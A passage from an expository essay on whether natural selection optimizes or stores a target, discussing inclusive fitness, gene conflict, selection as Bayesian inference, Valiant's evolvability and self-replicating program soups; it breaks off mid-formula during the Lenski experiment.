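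Chance variation in the number of surviving offspring also causes trouble for the propensity view. Sober uses an example from the biologist John Gillespie, in which any nest has about a one in ten chance of escaping predators. A bird can lay ten eggs in one nest or five in each of two nests. Either way, one offspring survives on average, but the variance is 9 with one nest and 4.5 with two. Gillespie found that fitness in such cases is approximately what you get by dividing the variance by the population size and subtracting the result from the mean. In a population of 100, this gives 0.91 for birds with one nest and 0.955 for birds with two. In a population of 10,000, the difference almost vanishes.

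Sober argues that fitness isn't always a propensity of the organism, because it can depend on the size of the population even when the organisms don't affect one another. He imagines a few cows in separate corners of a large pasture. Some always have two calves, and each of the others has one or three by the toss of a coin. The correct fitness of each strategy depends on how many cows there are. One could reply that each cow's chances of having one, two or three calves are a propensity, and that population size matters only when we ask about each strategy's share of the population. Sober accepts that the expected number of calves doesn't depend on population size. Even if he is right about fitness, his argument doesn't undermine the answer to the tautology objection, because we can estimate the variance and the population size before we count any offspring.

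### Fitness through relatives

So far we have counted only an individual's own descendants, but an individual can also affect how many descendants its relatives have. Suppose a bird would have raised four offspring, but raises only three because it helps a full sibling, who raises three more than it otherwise would have. By Hamilton's rule, a gene for such help spreads if the number of extra offspring the sibling raises, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the number the helper gives up. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, because that is the chance that a gene copy in one is also in the other by descent from a parent. Three times one half is 1.5, which is more than the one offspring given up, so the gene spreads.

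Hamilton called the corresponding quantity inclusive fitness. To calculate it, we count an individual's own offspring, leave out any that are due to others' help, and add the individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. The bird's inclusive fitness is 3 + (0.5 × 3) = 4.5, compared with 4 if it hadn't helped. We count only the sibling's three extra offspring because the bird's help didn't produce the others.

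Many biologists think organisms appear to maximize inclusive fitness. *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?* (Lehmann, Alger and Weibull, 2015) tests this idea in a mathematical model. The model has infinitely many patches of habitat, each with the same number of adults. Offspring either stay or move to another patch, and compete for the places of adults that have died. Each individual inherits its parent's strategy unchanged. A strategy is uninvadable if any mutant strategy that appears in a population using it is certain to die out.

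Lehmann and colleagues prove that a strategy is uninvadable exactly when no mutant has a higher lineage fitness. Lineage fitness is a measure of invasion fitness, which is how well a rare mutant gene spreads. To calculate it, we follow the local family descended from the first mutant on a patch until the family disappears there. We then average the number of surviving descendants per member in each period, including those that moved away and the member itself if it survives. Lineage fitness is a property of a gene rather than an individual and covers many generations.

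They then ask whether individuals behave as if each were maximizing some goal of its own. This is true only if the uninvadable strategies are the same as the Nash equilibria of a game in which every individual pursues that goal. The first goal they test is the textbook version of inclusive fitness, an individual's own fitness plus its neighbours' fitness weighted by relatedness. The second is the fitness an individual would have if some of its neighbours acted as it does, with a probability equal to the chance that they belong to its local family.

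Neither goal works in general. In one example with two adults per patch, if few offspring migrate, individuals with the textbook goal would not choose the only uninvadable strategy. With other figures, they would settle on a strategy that mutants can invade. The textbook goal fails because relatedness is a single number, which can't capture everything about who lives with whom when the effects of behaviour don't add up. The other goal is more successful, but it can fail if a strategy changes how closely neighbours are related.

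Lehmann and colleagues do find a goal that works for almost any kind of interaction if selection is weak, meaning that behaviour has only a small effect on survival or reproduction. The goal combines an individual's own payoff, the payoff it would get if its neighbours behaved as it does, and its advantage over its neighbours. Suppose, for example, that each patch has two adults, which feed on the same plants. If one feeds with intensity x and the other with intensity y, the payoff to the first is x − xy − x². In one standard version of the model, when half of all offspring migrate, the three parts of the goal have weights in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1.

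If both individuals cared only about their own payoff, they would feed with an intensity of 1/3. They would choose 1/4 if they cared only about the payoff when both do the same, and 1/2 if they cared only about doing better than the other. The uninvadable intensity is 5/16. So they behave as if they cared mostly about their own payoff, somewhat about what would happen if both acted alike, and slightly about outdoing the other. The weights on these three concerns depend on migration, and if all offspring migrate, only an individual's own payoff matters.

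This is a good answer to the question of what individuals appear to maximize, but it doesn't identify a single target of selection. Lehmann and colleagues point out that many different goals lead to the same behaviour, because any formula that ranks the options in the same order leads to the same choice. The result also describes strategies that no mutant can invade, but it doesn't show that populations reach them. Lehmann and colleagues say that invasion fitness "at the genetic level" is what is "really" maximized.

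### Genes in conflict

When inheritance is fair, whatever helps an individual reproduce usually helps all its genes spread. But some genes, called segregation distorters, get into more than their fair share of eggs or sperm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the discovery of genes that spread without helping their bearers reproduce led some biologists to treat genes, instead of organisms, as the units of selection.

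Suppose that a distorter gets into 90 per cent of the eggs or sperm of individuals with one copy. Individuals have a fitness of 1 without the distorter, 0.9 with one copy and 0.5 with two. While the distorter is rare, nearly all of its carriers have one copy, and they pass it to 90 per cent of their offspring instead of the usual 50 per cent. The number of copies therefore grows by a factor of 0.9 × 0.9/0.5 = 1.62 in each generation, compared with about 1 for the normal version of the gene. If individuals mate at random and the distorter starts at 1 per cent of the copies of its gene, it makes up more than 60 per cent after ten generations. Eventually every individual has two copies and a fitness of 0.5.

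The distorter is a stronger counterexample than the defectors to the idea that selection maximizes individual fitness. It spreads even though its carriers always leave fewer offspring than individuals without it, whereas a defector does better than it would by cooperating.

Genes on other chromosomes don't benefit from the distortion. Such a gene will have more descendants if the offspring that inherit it don't carry the distorter, because those offspring are healthier. So while the normal version is still around, a mutation on another chromosome that restored fair inheritance could spread. Selection can therefore favour both the distorter and a suppressor in the same animals at the same time. The animal may have no single target. We can explain clearly why each gene spreads, but the two explanations refer to different quantities.

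If the target is always more copies of whichever gene we are considering, then each gene has a separate target. This definition also comes close to the tautology again, since the genes that spread are by definition the ones that make more copies. As before, it is not empty, because a geneticist could measure the 90 per cent in a few crosses, estimate how well carriers survive and reproduce, and predict the growth of 62 per cent per generation before looking at any wild population.

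### Whether selection is an agent

*Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (Veit, 2021), a review of Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), begins with the popular image of "mother nature" as an agent who chooses the best traits and discards the worst. Okasha distinguishes this image from another that biologists use more carefully, in which the organism is the agent and fitness is its goal.

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Okasha holds that we can usefully treat something as an agent only if it has unity of purpose. Organisms are the main examples because their parts generally contribute to the same goal, which is less often true of genes and groups. He also argues that treating organisms as agents and treating selection as an agent can each be justified without the other, although most people think of adaptation and selection as closely connected. An organism may be well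 designed for its own reproduction even if the process that designed it has no goal.

Okasha's requirement counts heavily against treating selection as an agent. The spread of defectors lowers mean fitness, which one would expect such an agent to try to raise. The agent would also have to help both distorters and their suppressors. This resembles Yudkowsky's remark about foxes and rabbits, except that distorters and suppressors are in the same body.

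Gardner (2019) objects that Okasha focuses too much on whether the idea of an agent describes living things accurately. He argues that a scientific concept is justified by its usefulness, so what matters is whether thinking about agents helps biologists form testable hypotheses. This standard is fair, and it also applies to selection itself. Someone who imagined mother nature trying to raise mean fitness would wrongly predict that cooperators spread, while someone who imagined each individual trying to leave as many offspring as possible would correctly predict that defectors take over. Neither would predict the distorter, but someone who imagined a gene trying to copy itself would.

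By Gardner's own standard, then, Okasha seems right to separate the two ideas. Treating selection as an agent works in some cases. If every year is dry, for example, "nature prefers deep roots" predicts the outcome as well as the equations do. But we can trust that prediction only if we already know that fitnesses are constant.

### Evolution as an observation

Some people go further and deny that selection is a process at all. An informal version of the argument, common online, is that evolution is only a selection effect and, unlike a chemical reaction or a foraging squirrel, doesn't do anything. Some molecules happen to persist and be copied, and we see the ones that did and imagine a direction. They also argue that DNA contains no "fitness level", and that if evolution were optimizing something, we should be able to say whether humans, chickens or ants are its greatest success.

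The question about species is reasonable to ask anyone who says that evolution optimizes without saying what it optimizes. But it doesn't count against selection within a population, where the variants being compared live and breed together. Deep-rooted plants can do better than shallow-rooted ones in a dry year even if there is no ranking of plants against ants.

If the claim that there is nothing but molecules showed that selection is not a process, it would show the same of storms, foraging and the square-root program, since none of these is more than its physical parts. The claim therefore gives no reason to deny that selection in particular is a process, though someone may still choose to describe the world only in terms of atoms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Roberta Millstein's description of selection as "a discriminate sampling process", meaning that physical differences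 between individuals affect which of them reproduce. If we changed those differences, or the weather, different plants would reproduce. The entry also notes that philosophers disagree about whether selection, in this narrow sense, is a cause. This serious dispute concerns what kind of explanation selection provides, not whether anything happens.

The comparison with a selection effect is also misleading because an ordinary selection effect only removes things. In the earlier example, one sequence of ten DNA bases is the best out of 1,048,576. If we only filter existing sequences, we will probably need about a million of them to find the best one. But suppose each correct base helps by itself, and the best variant in each generation supplies the parents of the next. A sequence has 30 possible single-base changes, so ten rounds of trying all of them will produce the best sequence from any starting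 point, in at most 300 trials. The survivors of each round determine which variants can arise in the next, so the process can produce a sequence that was not in the original population. This doesn't require anything to store the final sequence, but it does require some consistency in which changes help.

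## Whether selection learns what it is selecting for

Each generation descends from the survivors of the last, so a population carries traces of its past surroundings. If most plants on a hillside have deep roots, a botanist could take this as evidence of past droughts. Someone who thinks that optimizing requires an encoded target could therefore argue that selection does encode its target, spread across the gene pool. The most precise version of this argument starts from a mathematical similarity between selection and learning from evidence.

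### Fitness as likelihood

Bayes' rule describes how to revise the probability of a hypothesis when evidence arrives. You multiply its probability by its likelihood, which is how probable the hypothesis makes the evidence, and divide by the average likelihood of all the hypotheses so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Under selection, a type's share of the population changes in the same way. If x is the share, w the type's fitness and w̄ the mean fitness, the share in the next generation is

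x′ = xw/w̄.

Biologists call this the replicator equation, with shares in place of probabilities and fitness in place of likelihood. According to *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, Harper and Shalizi noticed the correspondence independently in 2009.

In the earlier example of the dry year, deep-rooted and shallow-rooted plants have fitnesses of 3 and 1, so their shares change from 0.5 each to 0.75 and 0.25. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random. The first lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent. If the chosen coin lands heads once, the probability that it is the first coin rises from 0.5 to 0.75 by the same arithmetic.

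Information theory measures the size of such a change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ x′ log₂(x′/x). Here it equals 0.75 log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 log₂ 0.5, or about 0.19 bits. A second dry year brings the shares to 0.9 and 0.1, which is 0.53 bits from the starting point. If the drought continues, the divergence approaches 1 bit, which is enough information to answer a yes-or-no question.

*Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) extends the comparison between selection and Bayesian updating to continuous time. It treats the mixture of strategies as an agent's beliefs, and a strategy's fitness advantage over the average as the rate at which evidence for it accumulates. No individual in the model has to reason, because the updating consists of changes in the mixture under the replicator equation.

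The correspondence between selection and Bayesian updating has limits because, as Harper points out in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009), fitness can depend on the make-up of the whole population. Cooperators, for example, leave fewer offspring as they become rarer, whereas a coin's chance of landing heads doesn't depend on how strongly anyone believes it is fair. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) keeps the correspondence by letting the likelihood depend on all the previous population shares, but notes that likelihoods in Bayesian statistics don't work like this. In an appendix to *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), Shalizi instead describes Bayesian updating as an especially simple case of the replicator equation.

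Mutation is a bigger difficulty, because it can introduce a type that the population didn't have, whereas under Bayes' rule a hypothesis with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* therefore likens each mutation, at least in asexual organisms in constant surroundings, to a small experiment that compares a mutant with its unmutated parent. If the parent's type leaves 2 offspring on average and the mutant's leaves 2.4, the mutation's effect is 0.4, and selection tends to retain it. This comparison suits the bacteria on the ampicillin plate better than Bayes' rule does, since their resistance came from new mutations. But a population has no experimenter to decide which outcome to measure.

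### What the record is about

The 0.19 bits measure how much the shares of deep-rooted and shallow-rooted plants changed, but not why they changed. The shares would have changed by the same amount if a gale had uprooted the shallow-rooted plants, or if a breeder had preferred the deep-rooted ones. In the earlier example of a useless stretch of DNA, the population gained 0.03 bits when one version spread by luck. A population that starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors gains almost a full bit as the defectors take over, while its mean fitness falls from 3 to 2. So information gain doesn't measure progress towards a target.

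Even if selection matched Bayesian learning perfectly, it would not follow that selection encodes its target. The person with the coin has beliefs about which coin it is. They may also aim to believe what is true, but that aim isn't one of the hypotheses, and Bayes' rule doesn't use it. If a gene pool held beliefs in this sense, those beliefs would model its surroundings, and the good regulator results already showed that a model need not include a goal.

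Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025), in *Redefining Fitness*, make the strongest case that selection accumulates such a model. They define a type's fitness in environment e as α(e)·p(e|s), where p(e|s) is the probability that type s "predicts" for that environment and α(e) is a scaling factor that is the same for all types. Over a long period, the growth rate of a type's numbers is then

ln α − H(E) − D.

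The first term, an average over environments, reflects how much growth they allow. H(E) is the uncertainty of the environment, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real frequencies of environments and the type's predictions. Only D differs between types, so the type with the most accurate predictions spreads. This definition addresses the tautology objection, because a prediction can be accurate or inaccurate before anyone counts offspring.

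In their example, a type has a fitness of 2 when it matches the environment and ½ when it doesn't. Dividing both figures by 2.5 gives 0.8 and 0.2, so a plant suited to wet years corresponds to a prediction that a wet year has a probability of 0.8. If 70 per cent of years are wet, that prediction is closer to the truth than the 0.2 of a plant suited to dry years. Over ten typical years, seven of them wet, the wet type's numbers grow by a factor of 2⁷ × (½)³ = 16, while the dry type's shrink to a sixteenth.

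However, the prediction depends partly on the soil. If richer soil raised the fitness of a matching plant from 2 to 4, the same plant would "predict" a wet year with probability 0.89, although nothing inside it had changed. Bettencourt and colleagues call their concept of fitness relational, so they might accept this. But part of the supposed model is then in the soil, much as half the information in Cummins's directions is in the streets.

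They also claim that selection maximizes the mutual information between population and environment, which is how much one could learn about either from the other. In their example, the mix of types comes to match the mix of environments, so 70 per cent of the plants would be of the wet type. This doesn't seem to follow if the types are fixed and breed true. If the two types start out equally common, the wet type makes up more than 99 per cent of the population after the ten years above, and one can learn nothing from a population with only one type about whether this year is wet. The derivation reaches 70 per cent by assuming that the type matches the environment every time, which requires organisms that can switch type.

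### Genes as representations

Philosophers have a separate argument that genes represent things. On teleosemantic theories, what a representation means depends on its biological function, and such functions usually come from natural selection. Ruth Millikan, who developed one of the first such theories, distinguishes the producer of a representation from its consumer. David Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The first call represents a leopard because climbing a tree is the right response for surviving a leopard. The other two represent an eagle and a snake for similar reasons.

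Shea (2012), in *Inherited Representations are Read in Development*, applies this approach to genes. The consumer is the system that takes an organism's genes as inputs and produces its traits. Extra copies of *ampC*, the gene for an enzyme that breaks down ampicillin, help a cell survive if the drug is present. On a theory like Shea's, the extra copies could therefore represent the presence of ampicillin as well as being a solution to it. Shea thinks genes are special among the causes of development because they transmit information that selection has generated, though he adds that some other inherited factors do this too.

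A reply, *Are Genetic Representations Read in Development?*, argues that reading in Shea's sense doesn't take place during development. Gene expression, in which cells use genes to make their products, does take place then, but the reply distinguishes it from reading. The objection matters because a part that nothing reads would not meet the second condition for encoding, that a process consults it.

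But even if Shea is right, the genes would not represent the target of selection. Survival helps determine what the leopard call means, but the call means that there is a leopard, not "survive". Similarly, extra copies of *ampC* might mean that ampicillin is present, or that the cell should make more enzyme. If their content were "this helps you reproduce", every gene that selection had favoured would have the same content, and the theory could no longer distinguish a gene for an enzyme from one for deep roots.

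A cell uses its genes to make enzymes, whereas selection changes the shares of types in a population. Selection uses the record as a starting point, because next year's shares depend on this year's. Altering the shares shows that they are not also a target. If someone swaps the shares of 0.75 and 0.25, so that only a quarter of the plants have deep roots, two more dry years will bring that share back to 0.75. The swap delays the population but doesn't change where it is heading, whereas a change in the weather can. The shares are therefore like the current guess in Flint's square-root program, not the formula that determines where the guesses go.

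If a population has two peaks of mean fitness, changing the shares of its variants can send it to the other peak. This doesn't show that the shares represent a goal, because a ball pushed over a ridge also rolls into a different valley, and we wouldn't say that its position represents one.

The replicator equation does not require a population to store a target, though a population could in principle do so. For example, each bacterium could inherit a chemical tally of its living relatives and mutate faster whenever the tally fell below a certain level. The tally would represent reproductive success and would affect how the population evolved.

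### How evolution can learn

The gene pool may still guide selection indirectly, by affecting which variants arise. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, stress that the mechanisms of evolution themselves evolve. Changes in how organisms develop alter the variation on which selection acts, changes in ecological relationships alter the selective environment, and changes in reproduction alter what offspring inherit. Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, argue that results about learning therefore apply to evolution. A system that improves in small steps can acquire knowledge from past experience and use it to direct later behaviour, without anyone specifying what to look for.

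Suppose that an animal's left and right legs need separate mutations to grow longer, and that each mutation occurs in one birth in a million. If the mutations are independent, they occur together in only one birth in a trillion. Now suppose that the best leg length has changed many times, but that legs of equal length have always been best. Selection could favour a way of developing in which one mutation lengthens both legs. When conditions next favour longer legs, animals with longer legs of equal length will appear in one birth in a million. This can happen even if the conditions are new to the species, because equal legs were also best in the conditions its ancestors met.

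This is a better candidate for using information about the past than the shares of deep and shallow roots, because the inherited pattern of development changes which variations appear next in the population. In a University of Southampton article, Watson says that natural selection can produce "significant features of intelligent problem-solving", and the article suggests that evolution may be able to anticipate what will be useful. That seems fair if anticipating means generalizing from past cases. *How evolution learns to generalise* adds that organisms can instead become so good at producing what was useful in the past that they are inflexible in new environments. For example, if conditions came to favour lengthening only one leg, the mutation that lengthens both would be a hindrance.

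Here the population has learned something about solutions, namely that good legs have tended to match, but it hasn't stored the standard by which legs are good. In *Toward a theory of evolution as multilevel learning*, Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2022) go further and try to bring all evolutionary processes into a mathematical theory of learning, in which replication and natural selection emerge from the learning dynamics. But describing a population's changes as learning doesn't establish whether it stores a standard, which depends on its physical parts.

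### One law for selection and algorithms

Frank makes the most general comparison between selection and learning in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*. He writes the change in a parameter, or in the average of a trait, as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

The force f is how much performance rises per unit increase in θ. The metric M determines how far a given force moves θ. For a population, M is the variance of the trait and f is the slope of a regression of relative fitness on the trait. Their product is the selection term of the Price equation. The bias b covers changes that don't come from the force, such as differences between offspring and their parents, and corresponds to the transmission term. The noise ξ averages to zero. With several traits or parameters, M becomes a matrix, so a force on one can also move another.

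The same formula fits the plants, the coin and the first step of the square-root program. For the plants, θ is the share with deep roots, and a fifth of the seedlings of deep-rooted plants have shallow roots. For the coin, θ is the estimated chance of heads.

| | Plants in the dry year | Coin that lands heads once | Square-root program at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric M | 0.25, the variance in root type | 0.09, the variance between the hypotheses | 0.001, the step size |
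| Force f | 1 | 1.67 | 4 |
| Bias b | −0.15, from imperfect inheritance | 0 | 0 |
| Noise ξ | 0 on average | 0 | 0 |
| Total change | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.004 |

These terms differ in other algorithms. Newton's method divides the force by the curvature of the function, which is 4 at x = 1, so M is ¼ and the guess moves from 1 to 2. Some methods for training neural networks add momentum, a bias that carries part of earlier steps into the next one. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the slope from a sample of the data, which adds noise.

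Frank also shows that selection changes the types' shares in the way that most increases average performance, compared with all other changes of the same length. Length here is a statistical distance in which a given change in share counts for more if the type is rare. The result assumes that fitnesses stay fixed during the change, so it also holds for the defectors, even though their spread lowers mean fitness once the fitnesses have changed.

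Frank says that the law isn't an empirical hypothesis, and he notes that most learning algorithms differ from selection because they are deductive. They calculate the next state from the present state and a performance function. The square-root program has a formula that gives the slope at any guess, while a population has only births and deaths. If all the plants have shallow roots, M is zero and root depth doesn't change, however severe the drought, whereas the program can calculate its next step from a single guess.

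Frank calls natural selection inductive because the shares change under forces that nobody has specified, and he says that selection implicitly infers something about those forces. That wording gives selection too much credit. A biologist can infer that the relative fitnesses were 1.5 and 0.5 by comparing the shares before and after the dry year. The population ends up with the new shares, but it doesn't keep the old ones or compare the two.

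If two processes obey the same equation, that is weak evidence that they represent the same things. The motion of a weight on a spring and the current in a simple electric circuit can obey the same equation, although the circuit contains no spring. Frank's law applies to a program that calculates with a written formula, a person with beliefs about a coin, and a hillside of plants, so fitting the law can't show that a process has anything like the formula or the beliefs.

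### Valiant's evolvability

Frank's law describes a single step. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which targets a population can reach in a realistic number of steps. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, treats an organism as a circuit that responds to its conditions, for example by making a protein when certain other proteins are present. An ideal function f gives the best response, +1 or −1, to every combination of conditions x. If r is the organism's actual response and D(x) is how often each combination occurs, its performance is

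Σ f(x)r(x)D(x).

In Valiant's model, an organism's performance is 1 if it always responds ideally and −1 if it never does. Selection favours variants with better performance, but it depends only on their total scores over many experiences, not on which cases they got wrong. A class of ideal functions is evolvable if a population starting from any circuit will almost certainly come close to perfect performance with a practical number of individuals and generations. For n conditions, Valiant counts n² as practical, but not 2ⁿ. With 100 conditions, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

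Valiant proves that rules of the form "respond only if all of these proteins are present" are evolvable when all combinations are equally common. Suppose the ideal is to respond only when proteins 1, 2 and 3 are present. An organism that always responds is wrong seven times out of eight, so its performance (the fraction of cases it gets right minus the fraction it gets wrong) is −0.75. If a mutation makes it respond only when protein 4 is present, it is wrong half the time and its performance rises to 0, even though protein 4 is irrelevant. Later mutations can add the three relevant proteins to the rule, which raises performance to 0.875, and removing protein 4 then raises it to 1.

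He also proves that some simple rules are not evolvable. Suppose there are 20 proteins, and the ideal is to respond when an odd number of those in a particular subset are present. There are about a million possible subsets. An organism that uses the wrong subset agrees with the ideal exactly half the time, so its performance is zero, even if only one protein is wrong. Total scores therefore don't show which wrong subsets are closer to the right one. A learner who could see individual cases would do much better, because each case typically rules out half of the remaining subsets, and a few dozen cases are usually enough to find the right one. So evolution in Valiant's model is a restricted kind of learning.

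These results support defining optimization by its outcome. In the evolvable cases, the population reliably reaches the ideal from any starting point, although no circuit contains a description of it and the mutation rules don't depend on it. This goes further than Grafen's proofs, which don't show that a population reaches the optimum. However, Valiant assumes the ideal function, and *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions* calls it "possibly hypothetical". For a cooperator or a defector, the best response can depend on what the others do, so there may be no fixed ideal to reach.

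Valiant suggests that biological evolution as a whole consists of many stages, each with its own ideal function. Circuits that evolve in one stage provide inputs for the next, which can make new targets reachable. He calls this "evolvable target pursuit". The environment and the results of earlier stages determine which targets are reachable, but the theory takes each ideal function as given, so it doesn't predict what the next one will be.

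## Evolution with and without a written objective

Valiant's circuits contain no description of the ideal function, but he uses that function to score them in his theory. Some people who simulate evolution on a computer or breed a herd write down a target and compare every candidate with it, while others supply only an environment and let the programs or animals reproduce. With a computer program, at least, we can read the code to see whether it stores a target.

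### Targets in the code and in the breeder

The biologist Richard Dawkins described the best-known example in his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. His Weasel program starts with a random string of 28 letters and spaces and makes many copies of it, with occasional errors. It picks the copy that most resembles a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, and copies that one in the same way. According to *Reflections on Dawkins' The Blind Watchmaker*, the program reached the line in 64 generations. Dawkins estimated that the same computer would need about 10³⁰ years if it guessed the whole line afresh each time.

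The program encodes its target by any standard, because it stores the line and reads it whenever it compares copies. Changing WEASEL to WALRUS in the stored line is enough to make later generations end in WALRUS.

Dawkins acknowledged that natural selection differs from the program because no distant ideal guides it. The program will keep a gibberish string if half its letters are right, whereas an animal with half an eye must be able to survive with it. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) illustrates the difference with a word puzzle. If any string is allowed along the way, HEAD can become TAIL in four steps, one for each letter. If every step has to be a real word, Arthur's route takes five: HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL. Some pairs of words may have no such route.

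Arthur also calculates what such a restriction costs. He replaces the copies with a single combination lock that has L lettered wheels, each of which has a chance p of landing on the right letter when it spins. If a wheel stops for good once it is right, the average number of spins is

- L/p − (L − 1) if the letters have to come right in a fixed order;
- about (ln L + 0.58)/p if they can come right in any order.

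If no wheel ever stops, the lock needs 26ᴸ spins on average. For the 23 letters of the line without its spaces, at one spin a second, these formulas give just under ten minutes, about a minute and a half, and 10²⁵ years. Keeping partial successes makes the method fast, as in the earlier example of ten DNA bases, even if only one route is permissible. This was Dawkins's main point, and it doesn't depend on a stored line. The program uses the line only to decide which changes to keep, and in nature, differences in survival and reproduction can determine which changes are kept.

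Engineers use a similar method, called a genetic algorithm, for problems whose answer they don't know. They write a rule for scoring possible answers. A program that designs simulated animals, for example, might score each body by how far it moves in ten seconds, discard the worst half, and mix and mutate the rest. The program encodes a target because the scoring rule is a physical part that it uses to select bodies, and changing "distance" to "height" in that rule would produce different animals. A genetic algorithm therefore meets the internal definition of optimization, though the simulated animals don't have to contain the rule.

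In animal breeding, the target is in the breeder's head or in a written breed standard. If a farmer who has bred cattle for weight decides to breed for milk, the herd starts to evolve toward higher milk yield, even though the farmer begins with the same cows and pasture. Whether this process encodes its target depends on whether we count the farmer as part of it. If we study only the herd, the farmer is part of the environment, as a drought is for plants, although the farmer has a target in mind and a drought does not.

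### Worlds with no fitness function

In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulation with no scoring rule in which small programs compete for memory and processor time. Ray wrote one 80-instruction program that could copy itself, and he allowed errors in the copies. Shorter programs spread because they took less time to copy, and Ray eventually found one that could copy itself with 22 instructions. Other programs, about 45 instructions long, had lost their copying code and used a neighbour's instead. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes these parasites, along with cases of symbiosis, as results of mutation and competition.

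A parasite in Tierra can't reproduce without hosts nearby, so its success depends on which other programs are common, as a defector's does. Tierra therefore doesn't simply optimize for short programs. The later simulation Avida is a mixed case. It contains a written list of calculations that earn a program extra running time, but a program still spreads only by copying itself.

Ray and the designers of Avida each started with a hand-written replicator. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without one, filling a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. Their language, based on the minimal language Brainfuck, has ten instructions, so most of the 256 possible bytes do nothing when executed. In each round, or epoch, the computer joins programs in random pairs, runs each pair as a single program and separates the halves. Instructions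 and data share the same string, so either half can rewrite itself or the other. The computer never adds, removes or scores a program.

A self-replicator in this soup overwrites its partner with a copy of itself. When one takes over, the soup becomes full of repeated sequences, which the team detected by measuring how well the soup could be compressed. They did 1,000 runs of each of several kinds:

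| Kind of run | Share of runs with a takeover |
|---|---|
| 16,000 epochs, with some random mutation | 40% |
| 16,000 epochs, with no mutation and a fixed pattern of pairings | about 50% |
| 128 epochs | 0.3% |
| 128 epochs, with one handwritten replicator added | 22% |

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and one another. If replicators had usually been present in the random starting strings, the short runs should have produced more takeovers. If replicators had depended on mutation, removing mutation should have made them rare.

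In *BFF*, a follow-up from the same group at Google, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) questioned whether interaction is an especially good way to find replicators. They wrote a test that can recognize a single replicator before it spreads. It runs a program beside random strings for five generations, in several separate lines, and checks how many of the program's bytes survive. Using a slightly different version of the language, they compared the usual soup with programs that never interact. The table gives the average number of programs they tested before finding a replicator.

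| Source of new programs | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Programs run in pairs, as in the soup | 5 million |
| Fresh random strings, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Fresh random strings, with the mix of bytes that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Fresh random strings, half of the bytes instructions or the number 64 | 94,000 |
| Random mutation of 1 byte in 100, all bytes equally likely | 440 million |
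| Random mutation of 1 byte in 100, half of the new bytes instructions or the number 64 | 990,000 |

Mutation finds a replicator about five times faster than interaction if it favours the right bytes, but nearly 90 times slower if it doesn't. Knierim and colleagues chose the favoured bytes with some knowledge of what a replicator needs. The number 64, for example, makes it easier to place the reading and writing positions exactly one program apart. This choice gives the search a hint about the solution, but it isn't an encoded target, because nothing compares programs with it. The result shows that a replicator can be found without interaction, but not that the replicators of 2024 arose by mutation, since they appeared just as often without mutation.

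A replicator can appear when programs only mutate separately, but it can't spread unless programs interact. Knierim and colleagues also ran soups in which they cancelled any interaction that combined copied pieces into too long or complex a sequence. Replicators still appeared, but they no longer took over. Natural selection in Lewontin's sense begins only when there are copies that can compete, so it doesn't explain the first replicator. Neither the appearance of a replicator nor its spread requires a stored target.

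Agüera y Arcas and colleagues took one replicator from a soup of programs. It is a loop that copies one instruction at a time into the neighbouring program. It writes the copy backwards, but its own instructions read the same in both directions, so the copy works. The loop is the kind of solution a genome holds, but it doesn't count its copies or adjust its behaviour to make more of them.

In another version, the programs ran on an emulated Z80, a real microprocessor. Early replicators copied themselves by a roundabout method that writes two bytes at a time. Replicators that used the processor's instructions for copying whole blocks of memory usually replaced them, an improvement an engineer might have made on purpose. But in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, no replicator appeared even after billions of executions. The shortest one the team could write by hand was 60 bytes long,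 and still 25 in a modified version of the language. When the team put one of these in the soup, replicators often took over quickly. A soup full of replicators can therefore be an attractor even when a random soup has almost no chance of reaching that state.

Anyone can check the code of these simulations, so they are better evidence than any study of living things that selection can improve a design without a stored score. They don't show that the improvement has a single direction, and their designers still had to choose the rules. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares the soup with Nils Barricelli's earlier work, in which replicators also arose from local rules, and notes that a fixed interpreter runs the soup's programs. The interpreter makes copying possible but doesn't rank the programs.

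### Using the ancestor as a yardstick

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* from almost identical cells. Each day researchers move a hundredth of every population to a fresh flask with a little glucose, where the bacteria multiply about a hundredfold, or 6.6 doublings, before the sugar runs out. Unlike breeders, the researchers don't choose which cells to transfer. They also freeze samples every 500 generations, so they can thaw the ancestor and grow it beside its descendants.

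Researchers measure relative fitness by mixing descendants with their ancestors and counting both a day later. If the descendants have multiplied 150-fold and the ancestors 50-fold, the relative fitness is ln 150/ln 50, or 1.28, so the descendants doubled 28 per cent more often.

In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted curves to the results of 50,000 generations. A curve that levels off at a maximum fitted less well than

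w = (1 + bt)ᵃ,

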